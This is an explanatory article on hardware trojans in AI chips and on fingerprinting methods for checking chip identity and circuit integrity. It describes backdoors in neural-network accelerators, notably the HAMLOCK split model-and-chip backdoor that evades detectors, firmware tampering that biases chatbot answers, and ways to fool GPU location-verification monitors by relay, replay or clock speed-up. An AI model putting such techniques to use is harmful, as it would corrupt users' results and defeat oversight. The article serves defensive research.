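# Hardware fingerprint monitoring of AI chips and the certification of chips that allow little testing

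## How an AI chip can be altered and why software checks miss it

In hardware fingerprint monitoring, an inspector or a circuit on the chip itself measures traits such as power use, signal timing or the duration of a standard calculation. These measurements form the chip's fingerprint, which the inspector or circuit compares with a reference. A mismatch is a reason to examine the chip more closely. Depending on the traits measured, a fingerprint can help establish which individual chip it is, whether its circuit matches the design, or whether it is operating normally.

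An AI chip is a processor built or mainly used to run or train neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on large numbers of learned values called weights or parameters. AI chips range from the graphics processors (GPUs) in data centres to small accelerators in cars and cameras. A buyer cannot see whether a chip contains the circuit its designer intended. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, in *Evil from Within*, consider it difficult, perhaps impossible, to verify that a finished chip with billions of transistors carries exactly the logic in its design. This also limits certification, a formal statement by an accredited body that a product meets stated requirements, because the body can vouch only for what someone has been able to examine.

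An altered chip is one whose circuit or package differs from what the seller promised because someone changed it on purpose. The term does not include manufacturing defects or design mistakes.

### From design to use

Engineers first describe a chip in a hardware description language, which resembles program source code. They rarely write the whole description themselves, because a company designing a large chip buys finished circuit blocks, called IP (intellectual property) cores, from specialist vendors. A block may be as small as a memory controller or as large as a whole neural-network accelerator. Design software turns the description into a list of logic gates and wires, and then into a layout, the geometric pattern that a factory will print.

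Most AI chip companies do not own a factory. They send the layout to a foundry, which builds the circuit in layers on silicon wafers. The foundry or a separate contractor cuts the wafers into dies, tests them and seals each one in a package. In data-centre chips, the package usually also contains stacks of memory. The packaged chip travels through board makers, server makers and distributors to the buyer, who installs it and loads firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages the hardware.

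Some AI chips are field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which leave the factory as generic logic and take on a particular circuit when the owner loads a configuration file. Others are application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), whose circuits are permanent.

Each handover gives someone a chance to alter the chip. According to Warnecke and colleagues, before production the designer could manipulate the design files, a vendor could supply a doctored block, an outsider could intercept files sent between companies, and the manufacturer could make changes. A single rogue party is often enough to compromise the chip. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) attributes the growing risk to the complexity of this supply chain, with its bought-in blocks and contract foundries.

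The opportunities for tampering change once the die is made. A packaging contractor cannot easily change a finished circuit but could mount a different die or add a component beside the genuine one. A distributor could sell an imitation. Anyone who handles the server can open it, and once the owner connects it to a network, an attacker may reach its firmware and memory remotely.

### Trojans and the traces they leave

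A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit. It usually has a trigger, the condition that activates it, and a payload, the action it then performs. The trigger might be a rare combination of internal values or a set number of operations. Lee and colleagues describe payloads that leak information, flip bits, falsify results or drain a device's battery. The chip works correctly until the trigger occurs, so a chip with a well-designed trojan passes the functional tests that follow manufacture.

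A trojan still takes up space and draws some current. Inspectors can look for it using side channels, which are physical traces of a chip's operation such as power use, timing, heat and electromagnetic emission. Attackers use the same traces to reconstruct secret data. But chips of the same design differ slightly in physical properties, including speed and power use, because of process variation in manufacturing, and a trojan whose effect is smaller than these differences is hard to detect.

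### Four kinds of interference

News reports and research papers use "hardware attack" for events that leave very different evidence behind.

A chip with a circuit added to its logic still comes from the right maker and carries the right markings. Designers, block vendors and foundries are best placed to make this change, and they can make it in every unit. That undermines the obvious test of comparing a suspect chip with one known to be unaltered. As Warnecke and colleagues point out, no clean version exists when the designer or a supplier inserts the trojan.

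A substituted or counterfeit chip is a used part sold as new, a cheaper model with a false label, or an imitation, delivered in place of the chip the buyer ordered. The motive is usually money, and the die may contain no malicious logic.

Physical tampering after sale requires access to the machine. Lee and colleagues describe attackers who probe the wires between processor and memory to read or change the traffic, disturb the supply voltage or clock to cause errors, or flip bits with lasers and electromagnetic pulses. A probe left in place is a lasting modification, but a voltage disturbance may leave no trace an hour later. Many data-centre chips have their memory inside the processor's package, which leaves no exposed wires to probe, so some security analyses treat that memory as trustworthy.

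The remaining case is an unaltered chip with corrupted memory or firmware, where the fault lies in the weights, the instructions or the management software. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) describes an extreme example in which researchers at the University of Toronto reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by flipping a single bit in GPU memory. The technique, GPUHammer, worked on Nvidia's A6000 cards, according to Eclypsium, a company that sells security products for firmware and hardware. Like related attacks, it reads certain rows of memory repeatedly until neighbouring cells change value. A fingerprint of the circuit would not have detected the attack, because the circuit was unaltered.

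FPGAs are a borderline case because their configuration file is data that also defines the circuit. Someone who can rewrite the file can add a trojan to a chip already in the field. Such a change belongs with the added circuits because the chip no longer runs the logic the seller promised, even though a microscope would show no change in the silicon.

### Why a sound model can give wrong answers

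Organisations that deploy AI systems can check a model in several ways. They can compute a cryptographic hash of the model file, a short number that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with the value the developer published. They can measure the model's accuracy on test data. They can also scan it for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when an input carries a particular mark. These checks normally examine the model as a file, or as it runs on a computer the tester trusts. The results apply to the deployed system only if its chip computes what the file specifies.

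Warnecke and colleagues broke that condition with a trojan placed entirely inside an accelerator. They modified a commercial Xilinx accelerator design, ran it on an FPGA and gave it a model that recognises traffic signs. The trojan replaced 30 of the model's parameters as they entered the accelerator. The model then misclassified stop signs bearing the attackers' mark as right-of-way signs 78.15% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary signs stayed at about 94%, the same as for the clean model after the usual conversion to lower-precision numbers. The trojan enlarged the circuit by 0.24% and did not slow the calculations. The model never changed outside the accelerator, so its hash would still match.

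The attack is hard to carry out. Someone must plant a programmable trojan before or during manufacture, and someone must gain access to a device in the field, extract its model and load the substitute parameters. Warnecke and colleagues think states and multinational corporations could do this. They also say the attack could be noticed by running many inputs through both the accelerator and a software copy of the model and comparing the answers. This would reveal a discrepancy, but not the backdoor or the mark that triggers it.

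### HAMLOCK: a backdoor in two halves

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) divided the backdoor between the model and the chip. The paper appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium, an academic computer security conference, in August 2026.

The attacker adjusts up to three of the model's neurons so that they produce unusually high values when an image contains the mark, which in these experiments is a small square. By itself, the altered model still classifies the marked image correctly. On the altered chip, a trigger circuit detects the high values and a payload circuit pushes the final result towards the class the attacker has chosen. The attack causes a wrong answer only when the altered model runs on the altered chip.

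The scheme applies to a customer who sends a model to an outside firm that builds or configures a chip for it. The customer may have downloaded a doctored model from a public repository. Training the model in-house gives no protection, because the firm can make the small adjustments after receiving the model.

Amgain and colleagues tried the attack on four image datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet's thousand categories, with three network designs. Without the altered hardware, the models put at most 0.6% of marked images in the attacker's class. With it, the one-neuron version of the attack succeeded every time, and the three-neuron version succeeded in 93% to 100% of cases. Accuracy on unmarked images fell by less than three percentage points. Retraining the model, a common way to remove backdoors, left the one-neuron version fully effective.

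Neural Cleanse and MNTD, two tools that examine a whole model for signs of a backdoor, flagged none of the HAMLOCK models. They also flagged none of the models with an ordinary, software-only backdoor that Amgain and colleagues used for comparison, so their failure cannot be credited to HAMLOCK's split design. Two other detectors, IBD-PSC and TED, give better evidence of the split design's effect. They look for individual marked images and need access to the model's internals. They caught between 81% and 100% of marked images when the backdoor was ordinary, but did no better than chance against HAMLOCK. Their highest detection rate against HAMLOCK was 26.6%, in a test where the detector also raised false alarms on 27.5% of clean images.

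Both of those detectors ran on the model without the altered hardware, where the model gives the right answer for marked images and there is no misbehaviour to find. Amgain and colleagues also used STRIP and BBCal, which need only inputs and outputs, to test the model and hardware together. Both performed close to chance, as they mostly did against the ordinary backdoor. The complete attack was therefore never tested against a detector that had worked on the ordinary backdoor. It is well established that scanning the model alone finds nothing, but how well a capable detector would do against the whole system is still unknown.

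The additions to the chip are small. Amgain and colleagues used commercial design software to obtain these estimates for a 45-nanometre process, and did not manufacture a chip. The lower figure in each range is for the one-neuron version and the higher for the three-neuron version.

| Network the accelerator runs | Original area (µm²) | Added area | Added power |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 95,044 | 0.08–0.10% | 1.14–3.39% |
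| LeNet | 157,554 | 0.05–0.06% | 0.02–0.05% |
| ResNet-18 | 2,840,087 | under 0.01% | 0.00–0.01% |

The trojan is the same size in every row, 71 or 100 square micrometres, so its share of the area shrinks as the host grows. It would occupy less than a millionth of a data-centre processor die measuring several hundred square millimetres. However, HAMLOCK attacks small custom chips for devices, and Amgain and colleagues exclude GPUs from its scope.

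They describe the trojan as undetectable because its footprint is small enough to disappear among process variation and environmental noise. They judged logic testing and side-channel analysis impractical and ran neither, though an extra power draw of 3.39% may be large enough to measure. One co-author, Swarup Bhunia, is more hopeful about defence. In Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, he proposes checking the finished silicon for malicious circuitry and monitoring the model's internal behaviour while it runs. He also expects the trigger mechanism to carry over to language models on custom accelerators, which his group is now studying.

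### The Eclypsium and Nvidia demonstration

On 29 October 2026, Eclypsium published research on attacks against the machines that run AI models. Nvidia was a partner in the demonstration, and the tests used its platform, according to *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026). *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) makes clear that the attacks tampered with firmware and software, although CNN's account, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026), emphasized hardware. A server's drivers, memory controllers and management processors all have some control over a running model, and an attacker who takes over one of them may be able to bias the model's answers. Such attacks corrupt memory or firmware but leave the chip itself unaltered.

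*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) describes two demonstrations. In one, researchers remotely changed a model's weights, which raised the probability it gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, a tampered model advised a person with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Eclypsium says that such an attack takes less than a minute, that users notice nothing, and that other makers' hardware is also exposed. Nvidia replied that the industry already knew of these scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block such attacks. Both claims can be true if some operators run without those protections.

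Eclypsium's report, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure and turn chatbots* (2026), attributes the problem to an "integrity gap", in which the operator verifies the model before loading it and a privileged component changes it afterwards. The accelerator trojan of Warnecke and colleagues exploits a similar gap, but it swaps parameters only once they are inside the accelerator. A trustworthy reading of the weights in memory during operation would therefore miss the trojan, although it would expose the change Eclypsium describes.

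### Demonstrations and incidents

All of these results are demonstrations. GPUHammer and the Eclypsium work used commercial AI hardware with unaltered chips. The two trojans involved altered circuits, but one was on an FPGA that the researchers configured themselves, and the other was a design that nobody has manufactured.

There is very little public evidence of AI chips being altered outside laboratories. Amgain and colleagues acknowledge that incidents involving neural-network accelerators have not been widely observed. They cite as precedents a backdoor that Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods reported in a military-grade FPGA in 2012, and a weakness in a Cisco secure-boot module. Neither was an AI chip, and researchers also found the Cisco weakness, showing in 2019 that an attacker could rewrite the module's FPGA configuration. Counterfeiting is the closest to an everyday problem.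 Osborne describes counterfeit chips slipping into global distribution channels, though counterfeits are evidence of fraud and seldom of a trojan.

The absence of known cases is weak reassurance, because the effects of a trojan that acts rarely would look like a random hardware fault, and few owners can investigate a fault down to the silicon. Such trojans may really be uncommon, though, since an attacker who can reach a server's firmware gets a similar effect at far lower cost, without recruiting anyone at a design house or foundry. Planting a circuit makes most sense when the target's software is well guarded or the change has to survive every reinstallation.

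## Fingerprints that identify a chip

An identity fingerprint helps an inspector decide whether a chip is the same one that someone measured earlier, so it is well suited to detecting substituted and counterfeit chips. Markings are poor evidence. Counterfeiters now copy packaging, serial numbers and some of a chip's logical behaviour, according to *Stopping Counterfeits with Physics* (2026), a summary by the semiconductor industry association SEMI of a talk by Bertrand Cambou of High Entropy Security. Process variation is harder to copy because even the original factory cannot control it.

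### Enrolment, challenge and response

A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit or procedure that turns process variation into responses specific to one chip and hard to copy. One common type uses ring oscillators, loops of logic gates in which a signal circulates continuously. Loops of the same design run at slightly different frequencies, so the chip can compare them in pairs and output a 1 or a 0 depending on which is faster. Another type uses static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory built into most processors. When the power comes on, each cell settles at 1 or 0, and most settle the same way every time because of tiny differences between their transistors.

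*Introduction to Physically Unclonable Fuctions* (Garcia-Bosque, Díez-Señorans and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. At enrolment, a verifier sends the chip several random challenges, which are inputs such as a choice of oscillators to compare. The verifier stores each challenge with the chip's response and identity. To check the chip's identity later, the verifier sends it a stored challenge and compares the new response with the stored one. The chip passes if the two are close enough.

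The verifier might be the chip's maker, a buyer's laboratory or a regulator's server. It has to measure the chip before anyone can swap it, and it has to keep the stored responses secret, since an impostor who obtained them could replay them.

### Distances and thresholds

The Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two responses differ, is the usual measure of closeness for responses made of bits. The within-chip distance is between two responses from the same chip to the same challenge. It would be zero on a perfect device, but electrical noise usually flips a few bits. The between-chip distance is between the responses of two different chips to the same challenge. Ideally it is about half the bits, as for two series of coin tosses. A PUF can identify chips if the within-chip distance is almost always smaller than the between-chip distance.

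The verifier sets a threshold and accepts any response whose distance from the stored one does not exceed it. A false rejection occurs when the verifier rejects the genuine chip, and a false acceptance when it accepts a different chip.

Consider an invented chip with a 16-bit response. Each bit has a 10% chance of flipping when the genuine chip answers again, and a 50% chance of differing when another chip answers. If the bits are independent, the threshold has these effects:

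| Differing bits allowed | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.1% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 10.5% |

No threshold keeps both error rates below 1% for this chip, because keeping false rejections that low takes a threshold of at least 5 and keeping false acceptances that low takes a threshold of at most 2. With a longer response of 128 bits and the same flip rates, any threshold from about 21 to 50 meets both targets. Where such a range exists, *Secure Authentication in Wireless IoT* (2026) recommends the lowest threshold in it, which leaves the rest of the range as a margin against impostors.

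Real PUFs distinguish fewer chips than this arithmetic suggests, because their bits are not fully independent. *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 10-bit PUF that could distinguish 1,024 chips in theory but only about 256 in practice.

The right balance also depends on scale. An operator who checks 10,000 accelerators every week with a false rejection rate of 0.1% will see about ten false alarms a week, each of which may take an expensive machine out of service.

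### From browser tracking to data-centre GPUs

A GPU has many parallel processing units, and software can measure small differences between them without any added circuitry. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022), a study of online privacy, showed this with a web page that gave a slow calculation to selected units of a visitor's GPU and timed the whole drawing operation. Among ten identical desktop computers with Nvidia GTX 1650 cards, the best version of the method identified the right machine 95.8% of the time, against 10% for guessing. Among 23 computers with the same model of Intel graphics, it was right 63.7% of the time, against 4.3% for guessing.

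Laor and colleagues also swapped the processors of two computers. Both processors had built-in graphics, and each fingerprint moved with its processor, which is good evidence that it came from the chip rather than the rest of the machine. In a faster prototype, the GPU's units raced to acquire a software lock, and the order in which they acquired it was the fingerprint. This prototype reached 98% accuracy in 150 milliseconds.

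In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) apply a similar race to data-centre chips. They want to help governments confirm that AI chips stay where their owners say they are. They prefer fingerprints to cryptographic keys because an owner with laboratory equipment might extract a key. Threads (separate streams of instructions) run on all the GPU's processing units and race to read a shared counter and add one to it. Threads that arrive earlier read lower numbers, so the numbers from many rounds show the order in which the units reached the counter. This order varies from chip to chip.

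Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs and ran the race ten times on each chip with each of two seeds. A seed is a number that determines which threads compete and how long each one waits first. Each of the 480 runs took about 2.9 seconds. For each chip and seed, they used eight runs as the enrolment and the other two as later checks. They matched each check to the closest enrolled fingerprint, measuring distance as the sum of the absolute differences between the recorded numbers. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). Taking the better match from a pair of runs raised this to 100% (98.5% to 100%).

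Since all 24 chips were the same product, this is good small-scale evidence that software can tell apart AI chips of the same model. The test was easier than a working monitor's task because every chip was already in the database. The method always returns the nearest match, so it would also return one for a substitute chip that nobody had enrolled. Rejecting the substitute requires a threshold, and Tee and Happel report neither a threshold nor the error rates it would produce. In their measurements, within-chip distances were generally well below between-chip distances, but a chip's fingerprint occasionally varied widely between runs, and those runs would be hard to classify with a threshold.

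A database of thousands of chips will usually contain a closer wrong match than a database of 24. Tee and Happel expect larger collections to need more runs at both enrolment and checking.

### Why the challenge changes and the clock matters

If the verifier always sent the same seed, an owner could record the chip's response once, remove the chip and replay the recording. Tee and Happel therefore propose a fresh seed for every check, drawn from a range too large for anyone to work through in advance. They measured eight GPUs with 16 seeds and found that different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

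This protection slows enrolment, because the verifier can check answers only to seeds it has already tried on that chip. At eight runs of 2.9 seconds per seed, a chip checked weekly for five years would take about 100 minutes to enrol.

A short deadline for the chip's response leaves a cheat little time to compute the right answer or fetch it from elsewhere. The response time also limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, a signal covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip.

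A calculation lasting 2.9 seconds weakens that limit considerably. An owner who sped up the chip's clock to finish 1% early would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 kilometres. Tee and Happel recognise this danger and add that if the running time varies naturally, an owner can hide the extra travel time within the variation.

### Memory maps and the difference between a model and a chip

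Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, consider a customer who rents a GPU and wants to know whether the provider has switched it for another. Their program measures how many clock cycles each processing unit needs to fetch data from different parts of memory. The resulting map of delays reflects the wiring between the units and memory.

The delay measurements are very steady during continuous heavy work. An Nvidia RTX 5090, a consumer card, ran at full load for six hours at a median temperature of 62°C, and its delays were mapped about once a minute. The delays typically varied by 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025% of the average delay, and every map had a correlation of at least 0.9997 with the first.

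Alpay and Alpay then compared this card with an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card. Their classifier assigned every processing unit to the correct card using only the pattern of delays. But the cards are different products, with 170 and 188 active processing units, so counting the units would also have distinguished them. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that their study does not show that the method can tell two RTX 5090s apart, and they cite earlier research for that step. The map's stability over six hours does not show it either, because a map that came mostly from the layout all RTX 5090s share would be just as stable on every one of them.

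The method is useful for checking a chip's model. An older Nvidia V100 behaves as a single memory area, while a B200, which contains two dies in one package, takes about 30 extra cycles when data crosses between them. A provider who charged for a B200 but supplied a V100 would struggle to imitate that pattern. The check could therefore expose a cheaper chip with a false label, but nobody has shown that it would detect if one genuine B200 were swapped for another.

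### Heat, age and restarts

A chip's fingerprint has to keep matching its enrolment through years of use. Wang, Selimis and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers*, switched 16 small computer boards on and off for two years at room temperature and took about 175 million readings. The average within-chip distance rose from 2.49% to 2.97% of the bits, while the between-chip distance stayed at 46.8%. The within-chip distance rose because the transistor that holds a memory cell in its preferred state weakens with use, so the cell starts up less consistently. Wang and colleagues work for Intrinsic ID, which sells this technology, but their setup is simple enough for others to repeat.

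Temperature had a larger effect in the tests that Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems*. They enrolled 28 microcontrollers of two closely related models at 25°C and measured them again at 10°C and 50°C. At the enrolment temperature, about 4% of bits differed from the reference. At 50°C the average was 5.4% for one model and 7.7% for the other, and the worst single reading was 11.4%. The error rate depends on the difference from the enrolment temperature, so a chip enrolled on a cool bench will match its reference less closely when checked in a hot server. These differences are still far smaller than those between chips, and Wang and colleagues say that error-correcting codes can handle up to 25% wrong bits.

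*Detecting Recycled Commodity SoCs* (2017) treats age-related drift in SRAM start-up patterns as a sign that a chip sold as new has been used before, although only a small fraction of the cells are sensitive to age.

All of these tests used microcontrollers, and the evidence on GPUs is thinner and less reassuring. When Laor and colleagues restarted one group of desktop computers, identification accuracy fell to 50.3%. Some machines' fingerprints stayed stable, while others' changed substantially at every restart. A new version of the Chrome browser reduced accuracy from around 90% to around 60% with no change to the hardware. Temperature made no difference between 26.4°C and 37°C, but a busy data-centre chip runs much hotter than that. Tee and Happel leave heat, transport and power cycling for later research, and none of these GPU studies tested a data-centre chip over years of use.

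A verifier can deal with drift by loosening the threshold, but this lets in more impostors. It can also enroll the chips again at intervals, but then a chip that someone swapped in between checks would become the new reference.

### Simulated and relayed answers

An attacker can impersonate a chip without copying it if software can predict the chip's responses. With temporary access to the genuine chip, the attacker can collect challenges and responses and train a machine-learning model on them to answer later challenges. Garcia-Bosque and colleagues call such a model a mathematical clone and say that most PUF designs proposed so far are vulnerable to this kind of attack.

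*Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) recommends reporting how many challenge-response pairs an attacker needs to predict a PUF's responses with a given accuracy, because two PUFs that eventually become equally predictable may require very different amounts of data. A lack of successful attacks is weak evidence of safety. *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (2026) points out that a new design may seem resistant only because nobody has yet adapted an attack to it.

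The owner of an AI chip is well placed to try simulating its fingerprint, since they can run the fingerprinting program with as many seeds as they like. Tee and Happel did not test whether this would work. They say the scheme is secure only if the owner cannot predict the fingerprint accurately within the time allowed, and they suggest keeping several different fingerprinting programs in reserve. Cambou proposes "liveness" tests, which check repeated measurements for the natural noise and drift of a real chip. SEMI's account gives no error rates for these tests, and a forger could try to simulate the noise too.

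In a relay, an impostor forwards the challenge to the genuine chip somewhere else and returns that chip's answer. The fingerprint matches because the genuine chip produced it, so only the added delay could reveal the relay. Alpay and Alpay consider the reverse case, in which an owner moves the chip to a forbidden location and leaves another computer at the approved site to reply quickly. The fingerprint would expose this unless the computer left behind could reproduce the missing chip's map.

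### The right chip with the wrong circuit

If a foundry adds a trojan during manufacture, the chip is already altered when the buyer enrols it. Every later check compares the chip with that first measurement, so the chip passes. The check correctly confirms that it is the same chip but doesn't reveal the trojan.

Identity schemes depend on a trustworthy first measurement. *CPU-Auth* (Swift, 2024), which recognises computers by how their processors change speed, explicitly assumes that the attacker is absent at enrolment and that the stored reference is valid. This assumption is reasonable when a bank registers a customer's phone, but it fails against a designer, block vendor or foundry, who can tamper with the chip long before the buyer first measures it.

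The trojan can even be inside the fingerprinting circuit. In *TroPUF*, Marcarelli and Rezaei (2026) simulated four PUF designs and added trojans that activated after a particular sequence of challenges, a set number of uses or a challenge with a hidden property. While the trojans were dormant, the standard scores for uniqueness, consistency and randomness stayed within about 0.1 percentage points of the clean designs' scores. After activation, the responses became so regular that a simple model predicted more than 99% of them.

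Marcarelli and Rezaei simulated only the chip's logic, not the delays of real silicon, so a dormant trojan had almost no way to affect the responses. In a manufactured chip, the trojan's extra gates might change the delays slightly. An identity check would still not detect the change, because the enrolled fingerprint would already include it.

Alterations made after enrolment are easier to catch, but only if they disturb the trait that the verifier measures. Garcia-Bosque and colleagues describe an ideal PUF as tamper-evident, meaning that any attempt to modify it produces completely different responses. This protects the PUF itself, but a circuit added elsewhere on the die may leave the PUF unchanged. A trojan in an FPGA's configuration file may also leave it unchanged, because the file does not alter the silicon. Alpay and Alpay state that their method does not prove firmware integrity.

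A matching fingerprint therefore identifies a chip but does not show that it is free of tampering. In *PUFs in Security Protocols* (2013), Rührmair and van Dijk described "bad PUFs", which look normal from outside but have hidden features, such as a design that lets the maker simulate them. They considered simple identification less exposed to this problem than more elaborate cryptographic uses. Even so, they called for "certifiable" PUFs, whose holder could verify that the manufacturer had made them faithfully and that nobody had manipulated them since. They left how to build one as an open problem. An inspector who wants that assurance about a whole chip needs evidence from outside the chip's own history, such as its design or another chip known to be unaltered.

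## Fingerprints that reveal changes to the circuit

A circuit fingerprint helps an inspector decide whether the factory built a chip as designed. It can use the same measurements as an identity fingerprint, such as power use and signal timing, but the process variation that makes a PUF work can hide a trojan's effect.

### The method of Agrawal and colleagues

Dakshi Agrawal and four colleagues set the pattern for later work with *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* in 2007 (IC stands for integrated circuit, another name for a chip). UNM's *HOST Hardware Trojans III* (2017), a set of lecture slides from the University of New Mexico, describes their method, which has four steps:

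1. The inspector takes a few chips from a batch, runs the same test inputs on each and records a side channel such as power use, temperature or electromagnetic emission.
2. The inspector averages repeated readings to remove measurement noise, then works out how the chips differ from one another.
3. A laboratory opens these chips and compares their layers with the design. This confirms that the fingerprint came from sound chips, but destroys them.
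4. The inspector runs the same inputs on the remaining chips and uses a statistical test to flag any whose readings do not fit the pattern.

A power test can detect a trojan even while it is dormant. Part of a chip's power use comes from switching and rises with the clock speed and the number of gates that change state. The rest is leakage, which flows through every powered gate even when nothing changes. A dormant trojan adds some leakage, and its trigger circuit may also switch as the signals connected to it change. Running the chip at a fast clock speed and then a slow one helps separate the two kinds of power use.

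The method depends heavily on the test inputs. Agrawal and colleagues considered finding a small set that would exercise most of the chip and expose most trojans to be one of its main challenges.

### A small trojan among uneven chips

Total power is a poor fingerprint because normal variation between chips can hide the power drawn by a small added circuit. Suppose that sound chips of one design draw 100 watts on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) of 5 watts. An added circuit that draws 0.1 watts would raise a chip's power by only one-fiftieth of that standard deviation.

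The trojan shifts the chip's power use by 0.1 ÷ 5, or 0.02 standard deviations. If the inspector sets the limit at about 111.6 watts, 1% of sound chips will exceed it. About 1.05% of altered chips will exceed it too, so the test is barely better than picking chips at random.

Averaging many readings reduces measurement error but not process variation, which is a fixed property of the chip and so is the same in every reading. If each reading has a random error of 1 watt, averaging 10,000 readings cuts the error to 0.01 watts, well below the 0.1 watts the trojan adds. The inspector might then know that a chip draws 103.42 watts, but a sound chip could easily draw that much too, and the inspector can't tell that this one would have drawn 103.32 without the trojan.

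### Directions in which sound chips barely vary

Agrawal and colleagues looked for the trojan in power traces, which are successive readings of a chip's power use during a test. Process variation tends to move many of these readings together, since a chip with leakier transistors draws more power throughout the test. Some combinations of readings therefore differ greatly between sound chips, while others hardly differ. The Karhunen-Loève expansion finds these combinations, known as directions, and ranks them by how much the chips vary along each one.

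The inspector can then score a suspect chip along any direction:

zₖ = φₖ · (x − m) / √λₖ

Here x is the suspect chip's trace, m is the average trace of the sound chips, φₖ is the direction, and λₖ is the variance of the sound chips along it, which is the square of their standard deviation. The dot means multiplying each reading's departure from the average by the matching number in φₖ and adding up the results. The score zₖ is the chip's departure along φₖ, measured in standard deviations. Where λₖ is small, even a slight departure produces a high score, so a small trojan is easiest to see in these directions.

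Suppose that, in the earlier example, the inspector takes two readings, each with a standard deviation of 5 watts, which rise and fall together so closely that their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.05 watts. A trojan that adds 0.1 watts to the second reading alone shifts the difference by 2 standard deviations. With the limit again set to flag 1% of sound chips, the test now catches about 37% of altered ones. A trojan that draws the same power at both moments would leave the difference unchanged, so the test would miss it.

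Opening only a few chips keeps the cost down but makes the statistics less reliable. Ten chips can reveal at most nine independent directions of variation, while a trace may contain thousands of readings. A sound eleventh chip may differ in a direction that looked steady across the first ten, and the inspector would then wrongly flag it.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the method in simulations of circuits for two encryption standards, AES and RSA, with process variation of up to ±2%, ±5% or ±7.5%. Some trojans counted clock cycles and others checked for a particular value. Jin and Makris's *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint* gives the size of the trojans in the RSA circuit as 1.4% down to 0.01% of the main circuit, while UNM's slides give a range of 10% down to 0.01%. According to UNM, the results showed that signal processing could detect trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times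 smaller than the chip.

This is good evidence that the statistics can work, but simulated chips contain only the variation programmed into them. Jin and Makris consider the method useful when the trojan is fairly large and process variation is fairly low, and warn that complicated designs made with advanced processes may meet neither condition. HAMLOCK's trojan would be much smaller than even 0.01% of a data-centre processor.

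### Comparing regions of one chip

Another way to cancel process variation is to compare a chip with itself. Du, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Self-Referencing*, divide the circuit into regions and choose test inputs that keep one region busy while the others do as little as possible. They measure the supply current for each region in turn, then calculate the relative difference between every pair:

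Sᵢⱼ = (Iᵢ − Iⱼ) / Iᵢ

Iᵢ and Iⱼ are the currents of the two regions. If they are 100 and 80 milliamps, the result is 0.200. In a chip that draws 10% more current throughout, they are 110 and 88 milliamps, and the result is still 0.200. If a trojan adds 1 milliamp to the second region of that chip, the result falls to 0.191. The inspector subtracts the expected value from the result for each pair, squares the differences and adds them up. The chip fails if the total exceeds a set limit.

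The comparison also makes the trojan's current easier to see, because it is a larger share of one region's current than of the whole chip's. Du and colleagues say that if a design doubles in size, dividing it into twice as many regions preserves the test's sensitivity.

In simulations of two circuits, the trojan took up less than 0.01% of the area, and the voltage at which transistors switch on could vary by up to 20%. For an arithmetic unit, the test caught 94.1% of altered chips and wrongly flagged 0.9% of sound ones. For a digital filter, it caught 93.4% of altered chips and wrongly flagged 2.28% of sound ones.

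A very small hardware trial supports them. Du and colleagues loaded a simple processor onto ten FPGAs and added a trojan occupying 0.08% of the area to two of them. The test picked out both and identified the affected region. However, the two sound chips in the test were among the eight used to set the limit, so the trial gives no independent measure of false alarms.

The method cancels only the variation that the regions share. Neighbouring regions tend to have similar transistors, but regions far apart on a large die may differ more. An AI chip contains many copies of the same processing unit, which should all draw nearly the same current and so be easy to compare. But the comparison would miss a trojan in the unit's design, because the trojan would appear in every copy and be cancelled along with the process variation.

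In 2010 work that UNM also describes, Aarestad and colleagues compared leakage currents on 45 manufactured chips. Each chip had four supply connections and a grid of test cells that could imitate a trojan's leakage in thousands of positions. They plotted the current at one connection against the current at another and drew limits around the readings taken with every imitation trojan switched off. They then turned on imitation trojans in nine positions, at currents from 8 to 62 microamps. Correcting for differences in each chip's wiring brought more of these trojans outside the limits. Unlike most studies of circuit fingerprints, this experiment used real process variation, but its chips were small and built for the purpose, with special calibration circuits under the supply connections.

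### Timing signals along their paths

A trojan that is tiny compared with the chip may still be large compared with the wire it is attached to. A signal travels from one storage element to the next along a path of gates, and the time it takes is the path's delay. A trojan that inserts a gate into the path increases this delay.

Jin and Makris tested this idea in 2008 by simulating a small circuit for DES, an older encryption standard. They used 163 test patterns and timed each of the circuit's 64 outputs, which gave 10,432 delays per chip. For each output, they reduced each chip's 163 delays to a point in three dimensions and drew the smallest convex shape that enclosed the points from 990 sound chips. A chip passed only if its point lay in or near the shape for every output.

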